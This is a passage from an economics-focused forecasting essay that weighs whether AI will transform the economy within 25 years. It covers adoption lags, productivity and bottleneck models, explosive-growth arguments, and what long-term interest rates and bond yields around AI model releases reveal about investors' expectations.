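If the chance that Erdil gave for one decade also applied to each later decade, the chance of a tenfold software-only acceleration within 25 years would be about 23%. A forecaster who thought such an acceleration had a 50% chance of leading to transformative AI within that period would put the chance of transformative AI by this route alone at nearly 12%. That is compatible with the moderate form of the forecast but too high for the strong form.

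## Could capable AI still take more than 25 years to transform the economy?

Capable AI could still take more than 25 years to transform the economy if people keep a large share of the work, or if firms reorganise around AI as slowly as they once did around electricity. But slow adoption gives the forecast only limited support. Arvind Narayanan, a leading advocate of the view that AI will spread slowly, now expects it to transform the economy over the next couple of decades, which is less than 25 years. And calculations that show AI having only a small effect on growth depend on the assumption that it will take over few tasks, which is the main point in dispute.

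### Four stages and an old factory

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that better AI affects the economy only after several stages, each with its own speed limit. The first is invention, the development of new methods such as large language models. Innovation then turns these methods into products, and adoption follows when people and firms decide to use them. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, describes the last stage, in which firms change their processes and structures, and societies change their laws and norms, to suit the products.

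The later stages also slow the earlier ones, because developers need lessons from real use to make the next improvement. The chess program AlphaZero surpassed every human after about three hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars took two decades because developers had to test each version on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much valuable work to resemble driving more than chess, because firms have much unwritten know-how and societies will not let AI run quick experiments on patients or national economies.

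Each stage needs its own kind of evidence. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan pairs invention with benchmarks, innovation with studies of how much a tool helps its users, early adoption with surveys, and the final stage with economic indicators. A record score on a mathematics test is therefore evidence only about invention.

Those who expect a slow transformation cite the electrification of factories. DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* retells the economic historian Paul David's account, in which American factories took nearly half a century after the invention of the dynamo in the 1870s to reorganise around electricity. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the floor to suit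 the work. The economist Tyler Cowen said in a talk about life after AGI that the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity as well as it could.

Delays of 40 and 50 years from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would end in 2062 and 2072. But factories had to wait for power stations and wires, whereas most offices already have the internet connection AI requires. By August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, while personal computers had reached only 20% three years after their mass-market launch. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a PC cost far more to try, and that most of the 40% used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

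In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers in July, Narayanan (2026) says he thinks today's AI could already transform the economy if firms could overcome barriers outside the laboratory, such as unreliable agents, old computer systems, unwritten know-how and regulation. He expects firms and governments to deal with these gradually "over the next couple of decades", even if models stop improving. He also calls AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. If he is right about both, transformative AI will probably arrive in the 2040s, though elsewhere in the talk he says only "decades", which leaves room for a later date. He also accepts that AI could leap ahead suddenly, perhaps by improving itself, in which case his framework would be a poor guide.

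The slow path depends partly on people's choices. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends that people stay in control of AI, and predicts that they will, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. *Lab vs. Life* therefore reads the essay as relying on one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that no fast path leads to AI general enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and the choice is for societies to resist the temptation to remove human control. For that choice to delay transformation past 2051, firms and governments in every major economy would have to keep people in control for 25 years, even when relaxing control could give them an advantage over rivals.

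### Two-thirds of one percent

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu produced one of the best-known low estimates of AI's effect. He calculated how much AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He used Hulten's theorem, under which the gain roughly equals the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average saving on those tasks. He split the share and the saving into two factors each.

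| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI could affect | 20% | Ratings of tasks by GPT-4, weighted by wages |
| Share of that work for which AI would pay within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | Average of two experiments, on writing and customer service |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | US industry statistics |

The gain is then

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066,

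or 0.66% over the whole decade. Acemoglu lowered this to 0.53% because some tasks will be harder for AI to learn than those in the experiments. With the extra investment that AI would encourage, he put the gain in GDP between about 0.9% and 1.6%.

These values describe the AI of 2022 and 2023. In the writing experiment, people using ChatGPT-3.5 finished 40% faster. In the customer-service experiment, staff with an AI assistant worked 14% faster. Acemoglu left out a third experiment, in which programmers worked 56% faster, because the task suited the software unusually well. Including it would raise the result only to 0.89%. His only estimate of where AI would be profitable was for computer vision, so he applied it to everything. He wrote that the result would change much only if AI affected a larger share of tasks.

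Suppose AI did all the work that people can do from home, which accounts for 46% of US wages, for a tenth of what the workers cost. Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of 0.46 × 0.90 × 0.535, or about 22%, more than thirty times his result. Spread over 25 years, that is only 0.8% a year. But the formula relies on Hulten's theorem, which is reliable only for small changes because it ignores how the economy reorganizes when some tasks become very cheap.

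Acemoglu also left out AI's effect on science, because he thought large scientific advances from AI were unlikely within ten years. That effect is much harder to ignore over 25 years. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) distinguish innovations that stop adding to growth once everyone has them from two kinds with lasting effects, general-purpose technologies and inventions that improve research itself, as the microscope did. They find that generative AI has the characteristics of both lasting kinds. But they also note that economies have historically taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies. Acemoglu cites an earlier prediction that digital technologies would bring little productivity gain for at least 20 years while firms adjusted. Counted from ChatGPT's release, that adjustment would last until at least 2042,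 nine years before the 25-year period ends.

### When half of all tasks cost nothing

A bottleneck task remains slow or still needs people, so it limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the US and British economies, so even if AI doubled productivity in all three, total output would rise by only 20%, according to *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times. AI will do little for care work, construction and hospitality, according to the same article.

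A small model shows how far bottlenecks can hold growth back. Imagine an economy made up of many equally important tasks, with workers spread evenly across them. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. Acemoglu uses a value of 0.5 for tasks in part of his paper, which makes them poor substitutes: a flood of cheap legal documents does little to make up for a shortage of nurses. With this value, total output *Y* is the harmonic mean of the amounts *y* that the economy produces of each task:

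*Y* = 1 / (average of 1/*y*).

If every *y* starts at 1, *Y* is also 1. If AI then does a fraction *f* of the tasks in unlimited quantity at no cost, those tasks add nothing to the average of 1/*y*. If the displaced workers do no other work, the remaining tasks still have *y* = 1, and output becomes 1/(1 − *f*). If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has 1/(1 − *f*) times as many workers, and output becomes 1/(1 − *f*)^2.

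| Tasks that AI does for nothing | Displaced workers | Output multiplied by | Added growth a year over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stay put | 2 | 2.8% |
| 50% | Move | 4 | 5.7% |
| 90% | Stay put | 10 | 9.6% |
| 90% | Move | 100 | 20% |

For comparison, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) reports that the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s. It also gives Anthropic's three scenarios for annual GDP growth: 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4%. An economy that would otherwise grow by 2% a year would grow by about 5% in the first row of the table and 8% in the second. No large, rich country has grown by 8% a year for 25 years.

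Poor substitution between tasks is therefore not enough to give the skeptics' result. Even with an elasticity of 0.25, which makes bottlenecks much tighter, AI that did 90% of tasks would multiply output by about 21, or 13% growth a year, if displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. The result depends far more on how many tasks AI leaves to people than on the elasticity. To sustain 30% annual growth for 25 years, AI would have to take over about 96% of tasks, even if every displaced worker moved. A forecaster who expects AI to do half of all tasks by 2051 can confidently rule out growth that fast, but one who expects it to do 90% has to explain why growth would stay near normal.

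Whether workers change occupations also matters. A 55-year-old accountant may never become a nurse, but if careers last about 45 years, more than half the workforce would turn over in 25 years, and young people could train for the jobs that remained. The assumption that workers stay in their occupations is therefore more realistic for the first five years than for all 25.

The model exaggerates growth somewhat by treating AI as free. The error is small when many bottlenecks remain, but grows as they disappear. If AI made half of all tasks ten times as productive and workers stayed in their jobs, output would rise to 1.8 times its original level, compared with twice if AI were free. If it did the same for 90% of tasks, output would rise to 5.3 times its original level, compared with ten times. A more serious problem for the model is that human tasks can expand. Narayanan argues that as AI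 speeds up coding, software developers may spend more time deciding what to build beforehand and taking responsibility for the finished product afterward.

As with the automation of AI research, most of the speed-up comes late, so weak early growth is a poor guide to later growth. If AI's share of tasks rose steadily from zero to 90% over 25 years and workers moved to other tasks, growth would average about 10% a year in the first half of that period and 31% in the second.

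### Looking for the effects

The economist William Nordhaus tested whether such an acceleration was already under way in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defines the singularity as a point after which rapid improvements in computing make the whole economy grow faster and faster. It requires information technology to substitute easily for other inputs. If the economy were approaching that point, productivity growth should speed up, and a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital instead of workers. Most of Nordhaus's tests were negative, including the test of whether productivity growth had accelerated. Capital's share of income had risen, but so slowly that at that rate the singularity would be about a century or more away.

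Nordhaus's data predate ChatGPT, so his results can't show how AI systems that can do office work will affect the economy. But he did find that decades of extraordinary progress in computing had not set off an acceleration in economic growth. A skeptic can reasonably ask for early signs of one before accepting that AI will be different.

In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with no change to the question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If the share kept rising at that pace, 90% of firms would be using AI by about 2038. But a firm can count as a user without having changed how it works, so this projection only helps estimate when firms will adopt AI.

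Profits have been slower to respond. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* reports that in McKinsey's 2026 survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, only 37% said AI contributed to their operating profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* shows that this share was the same the year before, even though the share scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% among companies with revenue above $1 billion. These figures are respondents' own judgements and don't measure how much profit AI brought in, so the contribution could have grown a lot at firms that already reported one.

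Software is a better place to look, because programmers took up AI agents early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). This is roughly what one would expect if AI speeds up only the coding part of the job. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were perhaps a third of a software engineer's work before AI. If that third goes 2.8 times as fast and the rest is unchanged, the whole job takes 0.67 + 0.33/2.8, or 79%, as long, and output rises by 27%. The close match with the observed 30% is partly luck, since 180% is the top of a range and more coding activity doesn't necessarily mean faster coding. Even if coding became instantaneous, output would rise by only 50% on these assumptions.

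Unreliable agents are another obstacle. A company could use an agent with 70% accuracy if it always succeeded on the same 70% of tasks, but would struggle to use one that might fail at any task 30% of the time. Most benchmarks don't distinguish between the two. Narayanan's team measured agents' consistency, their robustness to small changes, their ability to recognise their own failures, and how much damage those failures did. Accuracy rose dramatically over about two years of model releases from three leading companies, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

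### "Where is the growth?"

By late 2026, AI was highly capable but had changed the economy surprisingly little. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with help from Claude. Williams reports that others have independently verified the proof. The same month, a columnist complained in Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* that his bank still had no chatbot that could reliably sort out a money transfer. The writer Richard Hanania argues that the missing growth and job losses are even more puzzling because people who predicted rapid improvements in AI have been right.

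One explanation is that most firms have barely started using AI. thezvi's *AI #193* quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who says that only about half of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue, have adopted AI, and that they spend very little on it. Dean Ball of OpenAI still comes across firms in the top 100 that don't use coding agents. A large European logistics company told the head of another firm that it couldn't use AI because of German works councils, which represent employees. Barriers like these could fall quickly if AI companies help firms install the technology. Anthropic has set up a joint venture, Ode, that places its engineers inside companies outside the technology industry, and the Mint columnist expects that banks with much better chatbots would force their rivals to follow.

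Narayanan suggests that firms that have tried AI without much success may know about practical limits that its developers don't. If low adoption were the only problem, heavy users should already be far ahead of everyone else. The modest rise in software releases suggests that even heavy users run into bottlenecks.

The Bennett School of Public Policy also questions whether there would be enough demand for what AI produces. Most economic studies focus on how far AI could raise productivity, and few examine what people would want from the extra output. Growth comes from meeting needs and wants, so a country could produce ten times as many legal documents without becoming much richer. This is a good objection to treating more code or text as economic growth, but it is less convincing for AI that could cure diseases or build houses cheaply, since people plainly want more cures and houses.

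AI companies' revenue is growing fast, but all of these explanations still fit the evidence to some degree. If the delay comes from a late start, it could be over within a few years, but if it comes from the need for human judgement, it might last for decades.

### Workers that an economy can build

All these explanations treat AI as a tool that people must install and organise their work around. AI able to replace workers could do much of that itself, by connecting to old software, learning a firm's habits from watching its staff, and redesigning the work. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI may be flexible enough to adapt to existing jobs, whereas firms had to reshape jobs to suit earlier technologies. If some firms still refused to adopt AI, start-ups or firms in countries with lighter rules could adopt it first and win their customers.

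In *AI is not a normal technology*, a post on the blog 12 Grams of Carbon, theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do. A developer could pay people to record themselves doing almost any task and then train the next model on the recordings. If that works for every task, people won't remain a bottleneck for long, and the limit in the earlier table no longer applies. Whether it works is an open question, because recordings show what workers do but don't always capture why.

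The economic argument for explosive growth starts from the same possibility. In a standard model, output depends on technology *A*, capital *K* and labour *L*:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6.

If *K* doubles and *L* stays the same, output rises by only 32%. If the economy also doubles *L* by building AI workers, output doubles. If some of the added AI workers do research and improve *A*, output more than doubles. The economy then has more to invest relative to its size, and growth speeds up.

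In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson argued that human population growth was once part of a feedback loop. More food supported more people, who had more ideas, which led to more food. This loop broke down when people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI workers could restore it, because their number would grow with investment. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the AI workforce could expand very quickly, and that automating many tasks within a short period would by itself produce a large jump in output.

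Explosive growth requires investment in AI to pay off quickly. Suppose an AI worker, including its chips and its share of a data centre, costs $50,000, and a tenth of the hardware wears out each year. If the worker earns $40,000 a year after running costs and its owner reinvests half, the AI workforce grows by 30% a year. If it earns $10,000, which is about what AI companies were taking in per advanced chip by Erdil's calculation, reinvesting half only replaces the worn-out hardware, and the workforce doesn't grow. For explosive growth, AI would therefore have to earn much more per chip than it did in 2025, or hardware would have to become much cheaper.

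Bottlenecks would eventually limit the boom even if the investment paid off at first. If AI can't do the last 10% of tasks, the earlier model limits output to 100 times its starting level, and AI workers earn less and less as the economy approaches that limit. But at 30% a year, output would take almost 18 years to grow a hundredfold. Even the fourfold limit for AI that does half of all tasks would allow about five years of such growth. So explosive growth can still start before a bottleneck stops it, provided AI takes over the other tasks quickly enough.

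Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to the idea that AI will cause explosive economic growth, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the difficulty of making AI do what people intend. They concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth, but that nobody should be highly confident it will happen. Land, energy and other kinds of capital may be hard to expand quickly, and nobody knows how strictly governments will regulate AI or how much superhuman abilities will be worth.

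Narayanan replies that the hardest limits come from processes that no laboratory can speed up. New medical treatments need clinical trials that often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, even if a very capable AI designed the drug. But a drug that began 15 years of trials in 2035 would finish them in 2050, within the 25-year window. Such delays would push transformation past 2051 only if they came one after another, or if AI capable of the work arrived late.

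If AI that can replace most workers arrives in 2035, the forecast will come true only if firms and governments take more than 16 years to absorb it. If it arrives in 2045, just over six years would be enough. A delay of a couple of decades from either date would therefore make the forecast true. But Narayanan counts the couple of decades from now, because he thinks the AI that firms already have is enough to transform the economy.

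## Do bond markets show that investors expect no transformative AI for decades?

Low long-term interest rates suggest that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth or human extinction within the next ten years or so, but they don't show that investors expect no transformative AI for decades. A one-in-four chance of transformative AI before 2051 would raise long-term rates by only about one percentage point, and other causes have moved rates by twice that in a single year. Economists also disagree about whether the prospect of transformative AI would raise rates at all. Long-term rates fell on average around the dates when AI companies released new models between 2022 and 2025.

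Market prices are still worth examining because investors can lose a lot of money if they misjudge the economy's future, while survey respondents lose nothing by naming the wrong year for AGI.

### Why growth and extinction should both raise interest rates

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published the argument as a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It concerns the real interest rate, which is the interest rate after subtracting inflation, on loans that last for decades. They start from the Ramsey rule, a standard result in economics:

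*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate of the economy or, more precisely, of consumption. The term *ρ* measures how much people discount the future because they are impatient and might not live to see it, and *σ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer.

People who expect to be much richer in the future have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, which raises interest rates. Chow and colleagues assume that people discount the future at 1% a year (*ρ* = 1%) and that each percentage point of expected growth adds one point to the real interest rate (*σ* = 1). Growth of 2% a year then gives a real rate of 3%, while explosive growth of 30% a year gives 31%. In the data they studied, real rates had never gone above 5%.

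The risk of extinction raises interest rates through *ρ*. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead in a year. Someone who borrows $10 at zero interest will repay only $5 on average, so borrowing is attractive. The interest rate would have to be 100%, so that the borrower owes $20, for the average repayment to equal the loan.

Investors who expect AI to cause either faster growth or extinction would push interest rates up, so an observer can use rates to judge whether they expect transformative AI without knowing whether they think it will go well. Share prices are harder to interpret because they could move either way. The risk of extinction makes shares less valuable, and faster growth raises companies' future profits but also raises the interest rate that investors use to discount them.

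### From a timeline to an interest rate

The jump to 31% assumes that everyone is certain of explosive growth. To allow for uncertainty, Chow and colleagues used probabilities from Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecast, which had a median of about 2040. They gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. They assumed that its arrival would bring a 15% chance of human extinction and an 85% chance that growth would jump to 30%. Without transformative AI, growth would stay at 1.8%. These assumptions give a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI had no chance of arriving.

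The increase is only three percentage points because a bond keeps its value if transformative AI doesn't arrive. Cotra's yearly probabilities add up to about a 63% chance that it arrives by the end of 2052. If it does, a payment in 2052 is worth almost nothing to the bond's owner, who is either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. The payment keeps its full value in the other 37% of cases, so investors should pay only about 37% of the usual price. At that price, a bond earns about 3.4 points more a year over 30 years. The increase is slightly smaller than that because AI that arrives in 2050 doesn't have time to make anyone that rich by 2052.

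The same reasoning explains why the chance of extinction has so little effect on the rate in their model. The rate is 5.8% if AI is certain to go well and 6.3% if it is certain to kill everyone.

The table gives their results for several timelines. The last column continues each timeline to the end of 2052.

| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate | Implied chance by the end of 2052 |
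|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points | 15% |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points | 30% |
| 45% by 2043 (close to Cotra) | 3 points | about 60% |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points | 88% |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points | 98% |

If investors expected transformative AI very soon, the effect on interest rates would be unmistakable, but if they saw a 30% chance of it by the middle of the century, ordinary economic news could easily hide the effect.

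### The rates investors accepted

The US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. It had averaged 0.7% over the year and had been below zero as late as March. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a rate of −2.4%, so its buyers agreed to lose purchasing power every year until it matured. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were decisively rejecting timelines of less than ten years and did not seem to put high odds on transformative AI even 30 to 50 years away.

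The first conclusion is much better supported than the second. With no chance of transformative AI, the model gives a rate of 2.8%, well above the actual 1.6%. Chow and colleagues attribute this gap to the model's simplicity, since it omits, for example, the extra saving people do when they are worried about the future. They therefore rely on how much AI changes the rate rather than on the rate's level. But measuring that change in real data requires knowing what the rate would have been if nobody expected transformative AI.

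If the 30-year real interest rate would have been 1.6% without any prospect of transformative AI, investors were ignoring that prospect, and the rate would have been about 4.7% had they shared Cotra's probabilities. If it would have been 0.5%, the observed 1.6% already reflected a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. These cases are hard to tell apart because the rate rose from −0.4% to 1.6% during 2022 alone. Chow and colleagues think high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more likely causes of that rise than AI.

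Some evidence suggests that growth and real rates move together, as the Ramsey rule predicts. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that high rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Using surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries, they also found that when forecasters raised their expectation of long-run growth by one point, the ten-year real rate rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, with an average of 0.53. If *σ* is 0.53 instead of 1, growth of 30% implies a real rate of about 17%, which would still be extraordinary.

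However, changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. The comparisons between rates and later growth also contain fewer independent cases than they seem to, because ten-year periods that start a year apart overlap almost entirely and growth in the four countries tends to rise and fall together. None of the countries came close to explosive growth, so applying the pattern to transformative AI means extending it far beyond the data.

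### Could anyone profit from correcting the price?

Chow and colleagues trust the low rates because informed investors can profit from a mistaken price, and their trades should correct it. As an example, they cite a 461% rise in the shares of lithium producers after the United States announced its hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, although the government had not revealed that the bombs contained lithium.

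An investor who thinks transformative AI is close can bet that interest rates will rise. When rates rise, existing bonds lose value, so the investor can profit by borrowing bonds, selling them and buying them back at a lower price. Chow and colleagues calculated that a three-percentage-point rise would cut the value of a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds by about 60%. They estimated that at least $1 trillion was at stake across the whole market for US government debt.

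Critics replied that the bet pays only if other people change their minds while money still matters. If rates stay low until AI kills everyone or makes everyone rich, the investor never collects a useful profit. An investor who foresees this might save less, but rates would move only if tens of millions of people did the same. If that is right, interest rates reflect what ordinary savers expect, and the best-informed investors have little influence on them.

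How serious this problem is depends on how much warning people get. Chow and colleagues point out that the bet can pay off years before transformative AI arrives, as long as others come to expect it. The bet fails if AI takes everyone by surprise. They add that someone who expects transformative AI soon gains from borrowing at a low rate even if the market never corrects itself.

The bet is harder to make on a distant date. An investor who expects transformative AI in 2045 might wait 15 years for others to agree, and would have to pay interest on the borrowed bonds the whole time. Shares in AI companies would be more attractive, since they can gain value whenever AI improves. Low rates are therefore better evidence of what investors expect for the next decade than for the 2040s. Chow and colleagues list testing how well markets forecast over longer periods as future work.

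### What happened when better models came out

If good news about AI makes transformative AI more likely, long-term interest rates should rise when an impressive new model appears. Andrews and Farboodi found the opposite in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026). They studied US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and keeps it until it matures. Average yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

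Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus forecasts to separate good news from bad. The median forecast date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 of the releases and further away around the time of 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that counted as good news because the date moved closer.

Many other things moved bond yields in those years, so the pattern could be a coincidence. Andrews and Farboodi tested this in two main ways. First, they replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same year, 5,000 times, and counted how often the random dates produced an equally large change. Second, they kept the real dates but shifted the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The table gives the resulting p-values, adjusted for the number of bonds tested. A p-value is the probability of seeing a change this large if releases had no effect,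 and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Shifted yields, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days either side | Shifted yields, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for good news over the shorter period and weaker elsewhere. A third test, of whether larger shifts in Metaculus forecasts went with larger changes in yields, similarly showed a clear link over 15 days and none over 30.

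Sixteen of the 30 release dates fell in 2025, so many of the periods overlap. OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and the collapse alone could have moved yields. The result remains statistically significant when any single release is removed, but removing some sets of two or three makes it insignificant. It also holds after adjusting for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

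### One finding, two opposite headlines

An earlier version of the study, covering releases in 2023 and 2024, also found that yields fell. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) quoted that version's abstract and answered the title's question with "No". Under the Ramsey rule, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome has become less likely. In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude instead that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moves the price of bonds that have no direct connection to AI.

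The reading that led to "No" has implausible consequences. In a simple model that treats all investors as one person, each release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or an economy so rich that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. If the second explanation accounted for the whole effect, the 30 releases would have lowered that yearly chance by 2.93 points in total. Investors would then have to have put it at 2.93% or more before ChatGPT came out, which amounts to more than 50% over 25 years. Yet Chow and colleagues concluded from interest rates at the end of 2022 that investors expected nothing of the kind.

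Andrews and Farboodi also find their estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. They discuss several other explanations, under which yields could fall while investors become more optimistic about growth, and say they can't distinguish between them with their data.

### How rates could fall while growth speeds up

The Ramsey rule links interest rates to the growth that lenders and borrowers expect in their own consumption, which may differ from growth in the whole economy. Suppose AI makes shareholders very rich but lowers wages, and the people who hold safe bonds depend on wages. If these bondholders expect their consumption to shrink by 1% a year, the rule with Chow and colleagues' values gives an interest rate of 1% − 1% = 0, however fast the whole economy grows.

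The economist Caleb Maresca has built a full model of this kind. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI that can automate most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11% in his baseline and lowers the safe interest rate to near zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Long-term yields fall only slightly, even if firms adopt AI very quickly.

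Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 2023. They argued that market prices give more weight to wealthy investors, so even if only a few people expected to become extremely rich, their reluctance to save would push interest rates up. They also argued that growth of 30% a year would be impossible unless the benefits spread through the economy. The first argument fails if the rich mostly hold shares and leave safe bonds to other people. The second is stronger, but it applies less clearly to growth of 11%.

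A year earlier, Maresca (2025) had reached nearly the opposite result in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, which assumed that richer households would control more of the AI workforce once it existed. Everyone would then compete to own as much as possible beforehand, and lenders would demand a high return for giving up wealth in the meantime. In the paper's baseline scenarios, one-year interest rates rose to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. So even whether rates rise or fall depends on how AI's gains are distributed, which nobody knows.

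Andrews and Farboodi cite another explanation, a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which the profits of an AI boom go mainly to wealthy households, which save a larger share of what they have. Their savings go into bonds and other assets, pushing interest rates down. In this model, most people could still expect to be better off.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron have proposed a third explanation, that good news about AI makes US government debt safer. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make the debt easier to repay, so investors would accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi checked the price of five-year insurance against a US government default and found no strong pattern around the releases, although five-year bond yields fell. This counts against the explanation but doesn't refute it. In any case, safer debt could offset only a limited rise in rates, because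 it can lower yields only by as much as investors had been charging for the risk. That is unlikely to have been several percentage points when the whole 30-year real rate was 1.6%.

None of the three explains why yields fell after good news but didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. Even around the 13 disappointing releases, the Metaculus probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by half a percentage point on average.

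Andrews and Farboodi also report a finding by the economist Daniel Björkegren that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only the developer can run, but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This pattern would fit Maresca's 2026 economic model if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely.

Chow and colleagues also identify cases in which their rule fails. Their 2023 paper notes that if AI brings new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar could stay valuable however rich they become, so they would have no reason to save less. The same is true if people care only about being richer than their neighbours. And if investors become less certain about growth, they may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version still finds that real rates rise with expected growth across countries,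 and its appendix lists models in which faster growth from AI would leave rates flat or lower them. Apart from the effect of uncertainty, these exceptions concern growth, so a higher risk of extinction should still raise rates.

### Real rates have risen since 2020

The rates Chow and colleagues observed in 2022 came at the end of a long decline that has since reversed. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, report that many estimates of the US natural rate of interest have risen by about one point since 2020. The natural rate is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. The estimates they plot for 2007 to 2025 are all roughly 3% or lower, so the rise has not brought real rates near the 5.9% that Cotra's probabilities implied.

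The natural rate isn't the same as the 30-year rate, but the two should respond similarly to long-run growth. If expectations of transformative AI had caused the whole rise, Chow and colleagues' model would imply roughly a 20% chance of it by 2043. That would contradict the strong form of the forecast, but not the moderate form.

Christensen and Rudebusch tested whether AI caused the rise in the natural rate. For each of four daily estimates of the rate, they added up the changes during the three-day periods around AI releases. If news about AI had driven the rise, much of it should have occurred in these periods, but the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits accounted for only about a fifth of the rise, and Federal Reserve meetings for none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle, and warn that they had only a few years of data,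 may have chosen some wrong dates and can't measure the natural rate precisely.

They found a change in the same direction as Andrews and Farboodi did, but a much smaller one. Thirty declines of a tenth of a point would add up to three points, about ten times what Christensen and Rudebusch found. Some of the difference arises because Andrews and Farboodi's longer periods overlap, so adding up the declines counts some days more than once. Christensen and Rudebusch's three-day periods also miss any change that starts two weeks before a release. Neither method captures what investors learn gradually, by using AI at work or reading about its progress.

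Policymakers also disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, who expects AI to raise the natural rate because firms will want to invest more and households will save less. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, thinks AI will hold down costs and inflation, which implies that lower rates would be safe. A Reuters columnist links rising borrowing costs to the boom in AI investment, which Goldman Sachs expects to reach $7.6 trillion over five years. If the columnist is right, building data centres could raise real rates even if AI never becomes transformative.

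In an interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth were not yet showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

### What a low rate can rule out

Suppose that Chow and colleagues' model is right, that investors are well informed and that everyone would share in the gains from AI. If investors gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years, long-term real interest rates would be 13 percentage points higher. Nothing else in recent history has moved rates that much, so low rates rule out that belief, at least among the people whose savings set them.

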